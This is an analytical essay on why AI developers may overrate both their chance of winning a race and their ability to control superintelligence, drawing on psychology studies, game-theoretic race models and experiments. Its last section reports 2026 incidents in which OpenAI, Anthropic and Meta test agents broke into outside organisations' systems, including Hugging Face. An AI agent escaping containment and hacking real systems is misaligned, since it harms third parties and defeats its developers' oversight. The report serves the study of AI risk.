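In the worked example, there is a wide range of cases in which the directors race only if they overrate both their chance of winning and their chance of keeping control. How common this is depends on whether the same people make both errors. Suppose 30% of companies overrate their chance of winning badly enough to matter, and 30% overrate their chance of keeping control badly enough. If the errors are unrelated, 9% of companies make both. The share is 30% if every company that makes one error also makes the other, and zero if none does.

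The two errors might occur together because a general habit of mind, such as optimism, raises people's estimates of both their chance of winning and their ability to control the AI. Or the errors might be unrelated in most people but both be common among those who race, because a race attracts people who think they can win and keep control.

### Optimism about what people think they can control

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good things were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad things less likely. The size of this bias depended partly on how controllable the event seemed. Weinstein suggested that people think of everything that improves their own prospects and forget that others may have just as many advantages. When he showed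 students the reasons other students had listed, their optimism shrank but did not disappear.

Frank McKenna (1993) tried to separate general optimism from an illusion of control by asking people about car accidents. According to Callisto's summary in *The Relationship Between Optimism and Perceived Control of Life Events* (2019), people thought they were much less likely than other drivers to have an accident when driving, but rated their risk as passengers the same as other passengers'. A general optimist should have felt safer in either seat, so McKenna concluded that the bias depends on feeling in control. David Budescu and Marcia Bruderman objected that drivers know their own intentions and precautions but know little about anyone else's. AI companies are in the same position, since each knows its own safety work in detail and sees little of its rivals'.

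Other studies also link perceived control to optimism, but they differ on how strong the link is. *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* found that perceived controllability strongly predicted how optimistic drivers were about particular kinds of accident. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of about 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people felt far more control over whether they caught the virus than over how ill it would make them. They were also more optimistic about infection (0.80 standard deviations) than about severity (0.35), but differences in perceived control explained only a small part of that gap.

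Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and found that people who perceived more control were significantly more optimistic. The strength of the link varied with participants' nationality, student status and level of risk, and with how researchers measured optimism. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, report that an earlier version of the analysis, covering 21 studies, found an average correlation of 0.49, which would mean that perceived control accounts for about a quarter of the variation in optimism.

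In these studies, "control" means influence over the event that people are optimistic about. For p, the closest equivalent is a company's belief that it can influence who wins, not that it can control a superintelligence. The research therefore doesn't show that a high c produces a high p. It does suggest that if a company sees losing control as a preventable accident, it will think the accident more likely to happen to its rivals than to itself. In the worked example, the two errors reinforced each other most strongly when the directors held this belief, because they then thought winning would make the world safer.

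Someone can also believe that anyone competent could control the AI, in which case winning would not seem safer. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe three groups of people who rated their control over whether they caught HIV. Those who felt more in control gave lower estimates of their own risk (correlations of −0.14, −0.28 and −0.24) and of other people's risk (−0.10, −0.29 and −0.10). In the second group, gay men at high risk, the correlation was about as strong for other people's risk as for their own.

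In studies that compared people's estimates with the actual risks, the bias seems to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. A developer could therefore judge its own c correctly and still be wrong to expect its rivals to do worse.

Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that people expected to do better than others when they felt they had a lot of control, but worse than others when they felt they had little. Both tendencies weakened when people thought the person they were comparing themselves with was similar to them.

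Some of the optimism in such studies may not be a mistake. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can produce the usual results for statistical reasons. Suppose 5 students in a class of 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows which 5. The average risk is 5%, so the other 95 are right to say theirs is below average. If those 95 answer −1 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the 5 answer 3, the class average is −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody is wrong. The objection is weaker against McKenna's comparison, because accidents are rare for both drivers and passengers.

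### Whether the same people make both errors

*Do positive illusions predict overconfidence in judgment?* (Hilton, Régner and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies of French students that compared several kinds of confidence in the same people. Two measures, like p, involve comparison with others. Students rated their academic abilities against other students' (self-placement) and compared their chances of good and bad events with other students' (comparative optimism). Two more measures concern control. Students rated their general ability to cope with difficulties (self-efficacy) and said how far academic success depends on a person's own effort (locus of control).

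| Correlation between | 221 students | 93 students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-placement and self-efficacy | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Self-placement and locus of control | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Comparative optimism and self-efficacy | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Comparative optimism and locus of control | 0.08 | 0.28 |

These eight correlations average about 0.16. Hilton and colleagues conclude that such "positive illusions" tend to go together, and many of their other correlations were stronger. But the link between rating oneself above others and believing in one's control was weak and varied between groups of students. The beliefs measured by the questionnaires may also be correct, since a student who expects to cope well may be good at coping.

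Even this weak link may come partly from how the questions are worded. One self-efficacy item reads "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough". Anyone who agrees with it is predicting success as well as claiming control, so a cheerful person will score high on both kinds of measure. Langer's broad definition adds to this overlap, because a single answer could count McKenna's drivers as both too optimistic and under an illusion of control. A fair test would need separate questions about the chance of winning, with no mention of control, and about control, with no mention of rivals.

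Mood may push both beliefs in the same direction. Sad or anxious people gave higher estimates of their own risk in experiments that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd review. Confidence also fell when people were about to learn the truth. Students forecast lower exam marks for themselves in the last few minutes before the exam than they had three weeks earlier, but they did not change their forecasts for the average student. Directors whose anxiety grew as superintelligence approached might lower both p and c. But nobody knows in advance when superintelligence will arrive, so their confidence may not fall until it is too late to make a difference.

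Difficulty can push the two errors in opposite directions. In Moore and Healy's experiments, people who took hard quizzes overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. Easy quizzes had the opposite effects. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 answers right, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 2. A student who struggled through it might guess 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her own score but thinks she did worse than the others.

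If the same task decided both winning and control, developers would therefore tend to make one error without the other. If the technology proved harder than expected, they would be too confident of their own results but would also overrate their rivals. However, building powerful AI and controlling it are different tasks. If building it proves easier than developers expected and controlling it proves harder, the same reasoning predicts that p and c will both be too high.

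### Market entry and war games

The best evidence of overconfidence about winning comes from experiments in which people act on it. In questionnaires, most people rate themselves above average. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples with over 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations, although it was smaller for abilities than for personality traits. But people risk nothing by giving such ratings, so the ratings may reflect a wish to think well of themselves more than a belief they would bet money on.

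In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo ran a game for real money. Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and each of the others lost $10. If the market had room for 4 and 10 people entered, for example, the entrants as a group lost $10. A random draw determined the ranking in some rounds, and players' scores on puzzles or trivia questions did in others.

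More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when it was random, and entrants earned less, so a taste for gambling cannot explain the difference. Players forecast the number of entrants fairly well, so they did not simply underestimate the competition. Many entered rounds in which they expected the average entrant to lose money.

Excess entry was greatest among players who had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skill would affect their earnings. They seem to have forgotten that their opponents had also volunteered knowing this, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. Someone who founds an AI company because she is exceptionally good at AI could make the same mistake by forgetting that rival founders are exceptionally good at it too.

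This experiment shows how hard it is to measure the two errors separately. Skill decided the result in some rounds and chance in others, and Langer thought this same difference produced a sense of control. A player who enters more often when skill counts may be overrating herself against others or may feel more in control, and her decision to enter looks the same in both cases.

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had players lead countries in a simulated dispute over a valuable resource. Players could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among 200 players. On average they predicted a rank well above the middle, so as a group they were overconfident. Players with higher expectations were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. The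 experiment did not vary confidence, so some players may have predicted a high rank because they already planned to attack.

Both experiments concern p. The players in the market could lose their stake and the leaders in the war game could lose a war, but neither experiment included the risk of losing control of what they had won.

### How a race selects for high estimates

Even if nobody is biased, the company that races hardest will probably be too confident. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, noticed that oil companies had earned poor returns on drilling rights they won at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. Every bidder estimated how much oil lay under a tract, and the company with the highest estimate usually won. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's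 curse.

Suppose five developers each estimate c, whose true value is 0.7. Their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on that value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.82. If the most confident developer races hardest, the leader of the race overrates its control by about 0.12 on average, even though no developer is biased. The highest estimate averages about 0.76 with two developers and about 0.85 with ten.

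These figures depend on the developers making independent mistakes. If they read the same papers and use the same tests, they will share some errors, so their estimates will differ less and the highest will be closer to the rest. But all five may be wrong together, and comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

The oil company that overbids mainly hurts itself. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which one actor's mistake affects everyone. In one of their examples, several scientists have each learned how to make a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. If each relies on their own judgement, the method becomes public as soon as one of them underrates the danger and publishes.

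The same thing can happen with c. Suppose a developer should build superintelligence only if c is above 0.8, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. If the true c is 0.7, nobody should build it. Each developer has a 16% chance of estimating c above 0.8, but the chance that at least one of five does is 58%. If the true c were above 0.8, having several independent developers would help, because one that was too cautious could not stop the others.

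A race can select for confidence in winning at the same time. Suppose companies use the simplest calculation, with a controlled win worth 100, and enter if racing seems worth more than a guaranteed share of 40. The true values are p = 0.5 and c = 0.7, so racing is worth 35 and none of them should enter. A third of the companies estimate p at 0.3, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.7. Within each group, equal numbers estimate c at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the two errors are unrelated. This table shows the value each company puts on racing, with the entrants in bold.

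| | c estimated at 0.5 | c estimated at 0.7 | c estimated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p estimated at 0.3** | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| **p estimated at 0.5** | 25 | 35 | **45** |
| **p estimated at 0.7** | 35 | **49** | **63** |

The entrants overrate both p and c, with average estimates of 0.63 and 0.83. On average they value racing at 52, about one and a half times its true value. But their two errors have a correlation of −0.5, because a company that judges its chance of winning correctly enters only if it greatly overrates its control, while one that overrates its chance of winning can enter with an accurate view of control. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because either can put a person in hospital.

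Selection can even hide a positive link between the two errors. As a rough model, suppose that the logarithms of the two estimates follow bell curves with equal spread, and that the most hopeful sixth of companies enter the race. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 among all companies, their correlation among entrants will be about −0.45. The correlation among all companies would have to be above about 0.66 for the correlation among entrants to be positive.

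The belief that selection inflates most depends on what the companies take into account. If they include the losses from defeat and catastrophe in the worked example, their confidence in control, c, affects their decision much more than their confidence in winning, p. With a guaranteed share of 5, every company that puts c at 0.9 would enter and no others would. These entrants would overrate their control by 0.2 but would be right, on average, about their chance of winning.

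Real companies also differ in their true chances of winning. One with more chips and better researchers may enter the race because its chance really is high. Others may enter without inflated beliefs because they value winning more or fear catastrophe less. Selection produces error only to the extent that mistaken estimates, rather than these other differences, determine which companies enter.

### Correcting for selection

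Actors who understand the winner's curse can allow for it. A careful bidder asks what a tract is likely to be worth if every rival turns out to have a lower estimate, and bids less. A developer could likewise assume that it is the most optimistic of the five and subtract 0.12 from its estimate of c. If all five do this, the chance that at least one wrongly builds the system falls from 58% to about 7%. The same adjustment also makes justified building less likely. If the true c were 0.85, high enough to justify building, the chance that at least one developer went ahead would fall from nearly 100% to 77%.

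To make this correction, a developer has to know how many others could build the system, how widely their estimates vary and how much evidence they share. It also has to know why others are holding back, since a company's decision to stay out is evidence about c if the company doubts its control, but not if it just can't afford the chips.

Pooling the estimates would work better, because the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, less than half that of a single estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing estimates where possible. Otherwise, they suggest that each actor consider what the others' inaction implies or defer to the group. But rivals in a race have reasons not to be frank. A company might exaggerate its control to reassure investors, or exaggerate the danger to slow its competitors.

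People often fail to make the correction even with money at stake. In laboratory auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1986, experienced bidders generally made a profit in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively when they should have been more cautious, and they lost money. They had apparently learned from earlier losses how much to bid in small groups without understanding why.

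No published study appears to have measured both AI developers' confidence in winning the race and their confidence in controlling powerful AI. Such a study would need to include people who decided against joining the race, because a survey of company leaders alone could find a negative correlation even if optimism raises both beliefs in most people. Errors about winning would be easier to detect. If five companies each put their chance of coming first at 40%, the total is 200%, so they are too confident as a group whoever wins. Estimates of the chance of keeping control can't be checked this way, because all five companies could keep control or all five could lose it.

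## What confidence in control does in models of an AI race

So far the directors have compared racing with an agreement and assumed that the company's rival would go along with whichever they picked. A real rival might keep racing while the company paused, or stop if it saw the company stop, so the directors also have to consider what the rival will do. Game theory is the study of decisions like this. In simple models of the AI race, a company that overrates its control may break an agreement it would otherwise have kept. Overrating its chance of winning does not have this effect by itself.

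### Four outcomes, three games

If each side can either pause or race, there are four possible outcomes. Both may pause, and each then gets its guaranteed share (S). Both may race. Or one side may build the AI alone while the other pauses, in which case it is certain to get there first. The game depends on how a side ranks these outcomes:

- In a Stag Hunt, a mutual pause is best, followed by building alone and then a mutual race. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game.
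- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, building alone is best, followed by a mutual pause and then a mutual race.
- In a Deadlock, building alone is best, followed by a mutual race and then a mutual pause.

The worst outcome in all three games is to pause while the rival builds, so a side that expects its rival to race will race too.

The table shows what each outcome is worth to the company in the worked example, given its directors' beliefs. The chance of keeping control (c) applies to whichever side builds the AI.

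| What the directors get wrong | Both pause | Company builds alone | Both race | Rival builds alone | Game they think they are in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | −20 | −48 | −76 | Stag Hunt |
| Their chance of winning | 50 | −20 | −36.8 | −76 | Stag Hunt |
| Their chance of keeping control | 50 | 80 | 42 | 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Both | 50 | 80 | 57.2 | 4 | Deadlock |

A Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when building alone is worth more than a mutual pause:

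cV − (1 − c)D > S

Solving for c gives

c > (S + D) / (V + D)

which is 350/400, or 0.875, in the example. The true c of 0.7 is below this threshold and the directors' 0.95 is above it. The chance of winning (p) does not appear, because a company whose rival has stopped is certain to get there first. However sure the directors are of winning, they will still see a Stag Hunt if they judge their control correctly.

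If a mutual pause is worth zero, the threshold falls to D/(V + D), or 0.75, as in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that states could not deter each other from building AGI unless they put the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%". On the post's assumptions, 50% is the right figure only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a pause is worth something, the figure is lower. With V and D both at 100 and S at 50, a 25% chance of catastrophe is enough to make a side prefer the pause.

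Confidence in winning matters once c is high. A Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Deadlock when a mutual race is worth more than a mutual pause, which requires

c > (S + D) / (pV + (1 − p)L + D)

This threshold is 0.97 if p is 0.5 and 0.93 if p is 0.7. Directors who put c at 0.95 therefore see a Prisoner's Dilemma if they correctly put their chance of winning at 0.5, and a Deadlock if they overrate it at 0.7. The post's main model has no Deadlock, because it gives both sides even odds and makes losing as bad as winning is good. Even a race with no risk of catastrophe is then worth zero on average, the same as a pause. A footnote adds that a side with better odds could be in a Deadlock, and a side that wrongly thought it had better odds would believe it was in one.

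The kind of agreement needed depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, the agreement only has to give the company enough assurance that its rival has stopped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the company would gain 30 by cheating on a rival that had stopped, so the agreement would need a penalty larger than 30. Directors who think they are in a Deadlock won't sign unless someone offers them a share worth more than 57.2.

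Errors too small to change the game can still make an agreement harder to reach. With the true figures, the company should pause if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will pause too. If it overestimates p as 0.7, that minimum rises to 36%. If it overestimates c as 0.85, which is still below the threshold, the minimum rises to 77%. The directors would still prefer a mutual pause to building alone, but they would need to trust their rival far more before they risked pausing.

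One deluded side is enough to prevent a mutual pause. Suppose the rival judges everything correctly but knows that the directors put c at 0.95. The rival would prefer a mutual pause, but it expects the company to race, so it races too. Each side then has a true expected value of −48, instead of the 50 it would have had from a mutual pause.

These results assume that only the first AI matters. In a comment, the post's author considers what happens if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose that when both sides race, both finish building their AI, each keeps control with a probability of 0.7, and a loss of control by either is fatal. The chance that both keep control is 0.49, and a mutual race is worth −123.6. The company would then do better to pause even if its rival raced. Game theorists call this Harmony, because each side prefers restraint whatever the other does. But if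 the directors put c at 0.95 for both sides, they would value the same race at 24.9 and believe they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When a pause preserves the lead

In the worked example, the agreement gives the company the same share however far ahead it is, so a company that is sure of winning thinks it has more to lose by signing. Roussel and colleagues model a different kind of pause. States that pause put safety first but can still win later, and if both pause, the more capable state will probably get there first. Depending on how costly a catastrophe would be and how far apart the states are, they find four "strategic worlds":

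- Safe Harmony, in which both states pause.
- Preemption, in which both race.
- Trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to.
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. According to the paper's formulas, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. At ratios between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Subversion requires one state to be more capable than the other. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both paused, it would pause and the laggard would race at ratios between about 1.0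 and 3.7.

In this model, a state that overrates its lead is more willing to pause. If it thinks it would win 70% of the time after a mutual pause, when the true figure is 50%, it will join the pause if a catastrophe is at least about 0.6 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. Overrating control makes a state less willing to pause. If it put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 5% instead of the model's 15%, and expected the same gain in speed, it would join only if a catastrophe was at least 6.8 times as bad as winning was good.

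Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the harm they perceive, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. They also cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence about governments' beliefs is indirect, and it does not separate how bad people think a catastrophe would be from how likely they think it is. The model keeps the likelihood fixed and varies only the harm, so a government that took the harm very seriously but was sure its engineers could prevent it would be hard to place in any of the four worlds.

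### A lead as a budget for safety

In the models so far, each side has two choices, but developers can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that decision. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. The winner's level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its precautions, and the fastest team wins.

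The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own. At 1, it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader takes precautions s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own precautions to just below s minus the leader's lead, and that is then its chance of a safe win. If it stays behind, the leader wins safely with probability s, which is worth (1 − enmity) × s to the second team. It will stay behind as long as

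s ≤ lead / enmity

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's precautions are 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the lead is 0.5 or more, it can take full precautions and there is no risk.

A team that is sure of its lead may therefore be more eager to race but also more careful while racing. The extra care helps only if the lead is as large as the team thinks. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.4 when it is 0.3, it will set its precautions at 0.8 and slow down too much. The second team, whose precautions are 0.3, will overtake it, and the risk of disaster will rise from 40% to 70%.

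Underrating one's position can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. But they add that a state that discovers it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

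Accurate information about rivals doesn't always help either. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other, just as it can with more teams or more enmity between them. For example, if two teams learn that they are almost level, neither can take many precautions without falling behind.

The teams in this model know exactly how much their precautions reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose instead that both teams underestimate that risk by a fifth at every level of precautions. Cutting precautions now seems less dangerous, so the second team is more tempted to overtake. With the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader has to cut its precautions from 0.6 to 0.35 to stay ahead, which raises the true risk of disaster from 40% to 65%.

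Even a real improvement in safety can increase the risk in this race. If a new method did reduce the risk by a fifth at every level of precautions, the teams would cut their precautions by the same amount, and the risk would be 52%, still higher than before. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it less carefully. Under an illusion of control, people become just as careless even though the technology is no safer.

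Sharing the prize reduces the temptation to overtake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, just as it would be if enmity were lower. Suppose that the winner must give away half its profits, and that the teams value donated money at 80% of what it would be worth to them if they won and kept it. An enmity of 0.5 then works like one of 0.28, and a lead of 0.3 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. But if the teams also underrated the risk by a fifth, the leader would stop at precautions of 0.83, leaving a 17% chance of disaster.

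### Racing without an illusion

Actors may not need an illusion to race. With the true figures in the worked example, the company would rather race (−48) than let its rival build alone (−76). If it has no way to reach an agreement, it should race even though it knows it will probably regret it. According to several economic models, this incentive could explain the whole race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether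 or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The result holds only if being first is worth a great deal and a firm that leaves the race can neither escape the catastrophe nor prevent it. A firm whose restraint influenced the others would have a reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too.

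Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, starts from a puzzle. Standard investment theory predicts that firms facing great uncertainty will delay costly, irreversible projects, but the United States and China are speeding up. Tan's answer is the cancellation described earlier, by which a shared disaster gives neither side a reason to wait. If it costs I to build AGI and the winner takes everything, a country will rush to be first whenever

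V > I / c

but building has a positive expected value only if

V > (I + (1 − c)D) / c

Tan's suicide region lies between these two values. If I is 10 in the worked example, the region runs from about 14 to 143, which includes the prize of 100.

An illusion of control that both sides shared would have little effect here on whether they race. If they put c at 0.95 instead of 0.7, they would race for any prize above about 11 instead of 14. They would also think that building made sense for any prize above 26, so they would expect to benefit from a race they would have entered anyway.

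It matters much more if a country thinks it is better at control than its rival. It then has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of control − rival's chance of control)

Suppose the rival's chance of control is 0.9. If the company correctly judges its own chance to be 0.7, it has reason to go first only if the prize is worth more than 100. If it thinks its chance is 0.95, the premium is 15. That is more than the cost of building, so the company would race to stop its rival from building first even if the prize were worthless. The premium also grows with D. Tan therefore predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would accelerate the race among actors who trust their own safety work more than their rivals', although many people hope such an accident would slow it.

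Tan compares going first with letting a rival go first at the same moment, so the comparison applies only when someone is about to build. If both sides can wait, they may use the time to make the technology safer. Tan accepts that a leader can take this time if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from ready. But the laggard could also learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

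*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the player with the loosest restrictions affects this risk, so a more cautious player gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are.

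The risk can be high even if nobody cares much about the prize. In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a player with a 10% more powerful system beats a single rival 57% of the time. Two rivals then accept a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, they accept a 42% risk.

Two rivals are the worst case in this model, as long as no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. With ten players, the two risks fall to 2.6% and 21%, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because, in their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the money towards speed. For Polborn's players, the only drawback of restraint is a lower chance of winning.

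In Polborn's model, one player's illusion can raise the risk for everyone. Suppose one of the two rivals in the 6.7% case thinks loose restrictions are half as dangerous as they are. It loosens them until it believes the risk is 6.7%, when the true risk is 13.3%. The other player knows the true risk but loosens its restrictions too, because holding back would no longer reduce the risk.

Each of these models assumes that the players know the risk, yet a dangerous race can still occur. Such a race is therefore not evidence that developers have an illusion of control, though the models don't rule out that real developers have one. By contrast, a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that in the scenario under discussion, everyone dies quickly because all sides share a mistaken optimism about what happens when they run ever more powerful AI.

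The two explanations lead to different predictions about who would welcome a halt. A company that races only because its rivals do would gain from a rule that stopped everyone, since a mutual pause is worth 50 to it and a mutual race −48. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be one reason AI firms call for regulation. Directors who overrate both p and c would oppose the same rule, because they think a mutual race is worth 57.2, more than the 50 from a pause. A company's response to a binding halt, verifiable by inspectors, would therefore be better evidence of its beliefs than the fact that it is racing. Support in principle is weaker evidence than that response, since a company can safely call for a rule it never expects to see.

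### An experiment in which players knew the risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

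Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player with a 60% maximum who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The researchers added the 10% group later because their model suggested that a low risk would produce a clearer contrast. Players often chose unsafe development in all three groups.

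The main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, pointed to the rival's behaviour instead. When two level players had both been playing safe and one switched to unsafe development, the other's odds of choosing it in the next round were nearly twice as high as if the rival had stayed safe. Players who were behind also chose it more often. When both had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' idea that a lead allows for more safety, but the evidence is weak. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development.

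Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the results do not establish what caused the players' choices. The risk was also private, so the study lacked the shared catastrophe that drives the economic models.

The experiment supports the view that people will cut corners in a race even when they have not been misled about the danger. The instructions stated the maximum risk, and the screen showed how much risk each player and their rival had built up. Players did not have to estimate the risk, so the study did not measure an illusion of control. They behaved similarly at 60% and 90%, which could mean that they knew the risk and thought the race was worth it, or that they did not expect the setback to happen to them. The researchers did not ask players how likely they thought a setback was, so the choices alone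 can't show which explanation is right.

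## What AI developers and governments have believed about control, and what happened

Unlike the players in that experiment, AI developers can't read their risk off a screen, so testing whether they overrate their control means comparing what they said and did in advance with what their systems later did. There was little evidence for such a comparison until 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability, and both companies published long accounts of what they had got wrong.

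### What a failure can show

A containment failure does not prove that the developer was overconfident. If the developer estimated a 5% chance of failure, it may have been right about the odds even though containment failed. To call it overconfident, we need evidence that it thought failure was less likely than that, either because it said so or because it took risks that made sense only if it did.

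The number of attempts also matters. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. An estimated break-in chance of 1 in 10,000 per run would have implied about 14 break-ins, more than were found, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have implied one or two. Anthropic published no such estimate beforehand. All six runs used faulty test environments from the same supplier, so they were not independent trials.

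Publicly known incidents are an unreliable guide to how well developers contain their models. They make developers look worse than they are because successful containment doesn't make the news, but they also leave out failures that a company never found because it didn't search its records. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted a similar failure. Meta later said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

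Outsiders see only what a company lets them see. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate its incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, but CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need much more, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

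### What company leaders had said about the danger

OpenAI never claimed to know how to control a superintelligence. Two of its leading researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in 2023 that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, quotes them in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*.

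Other leaders have been almost as frank. The table draws on *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Rendall and colleagues, and the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Who | On the danger | On the race |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2015, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | In 2017, told US officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
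| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By 2025, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25% | In 2024, wanted allied countries to build AI quickly and keep key chips from rivals |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | – |
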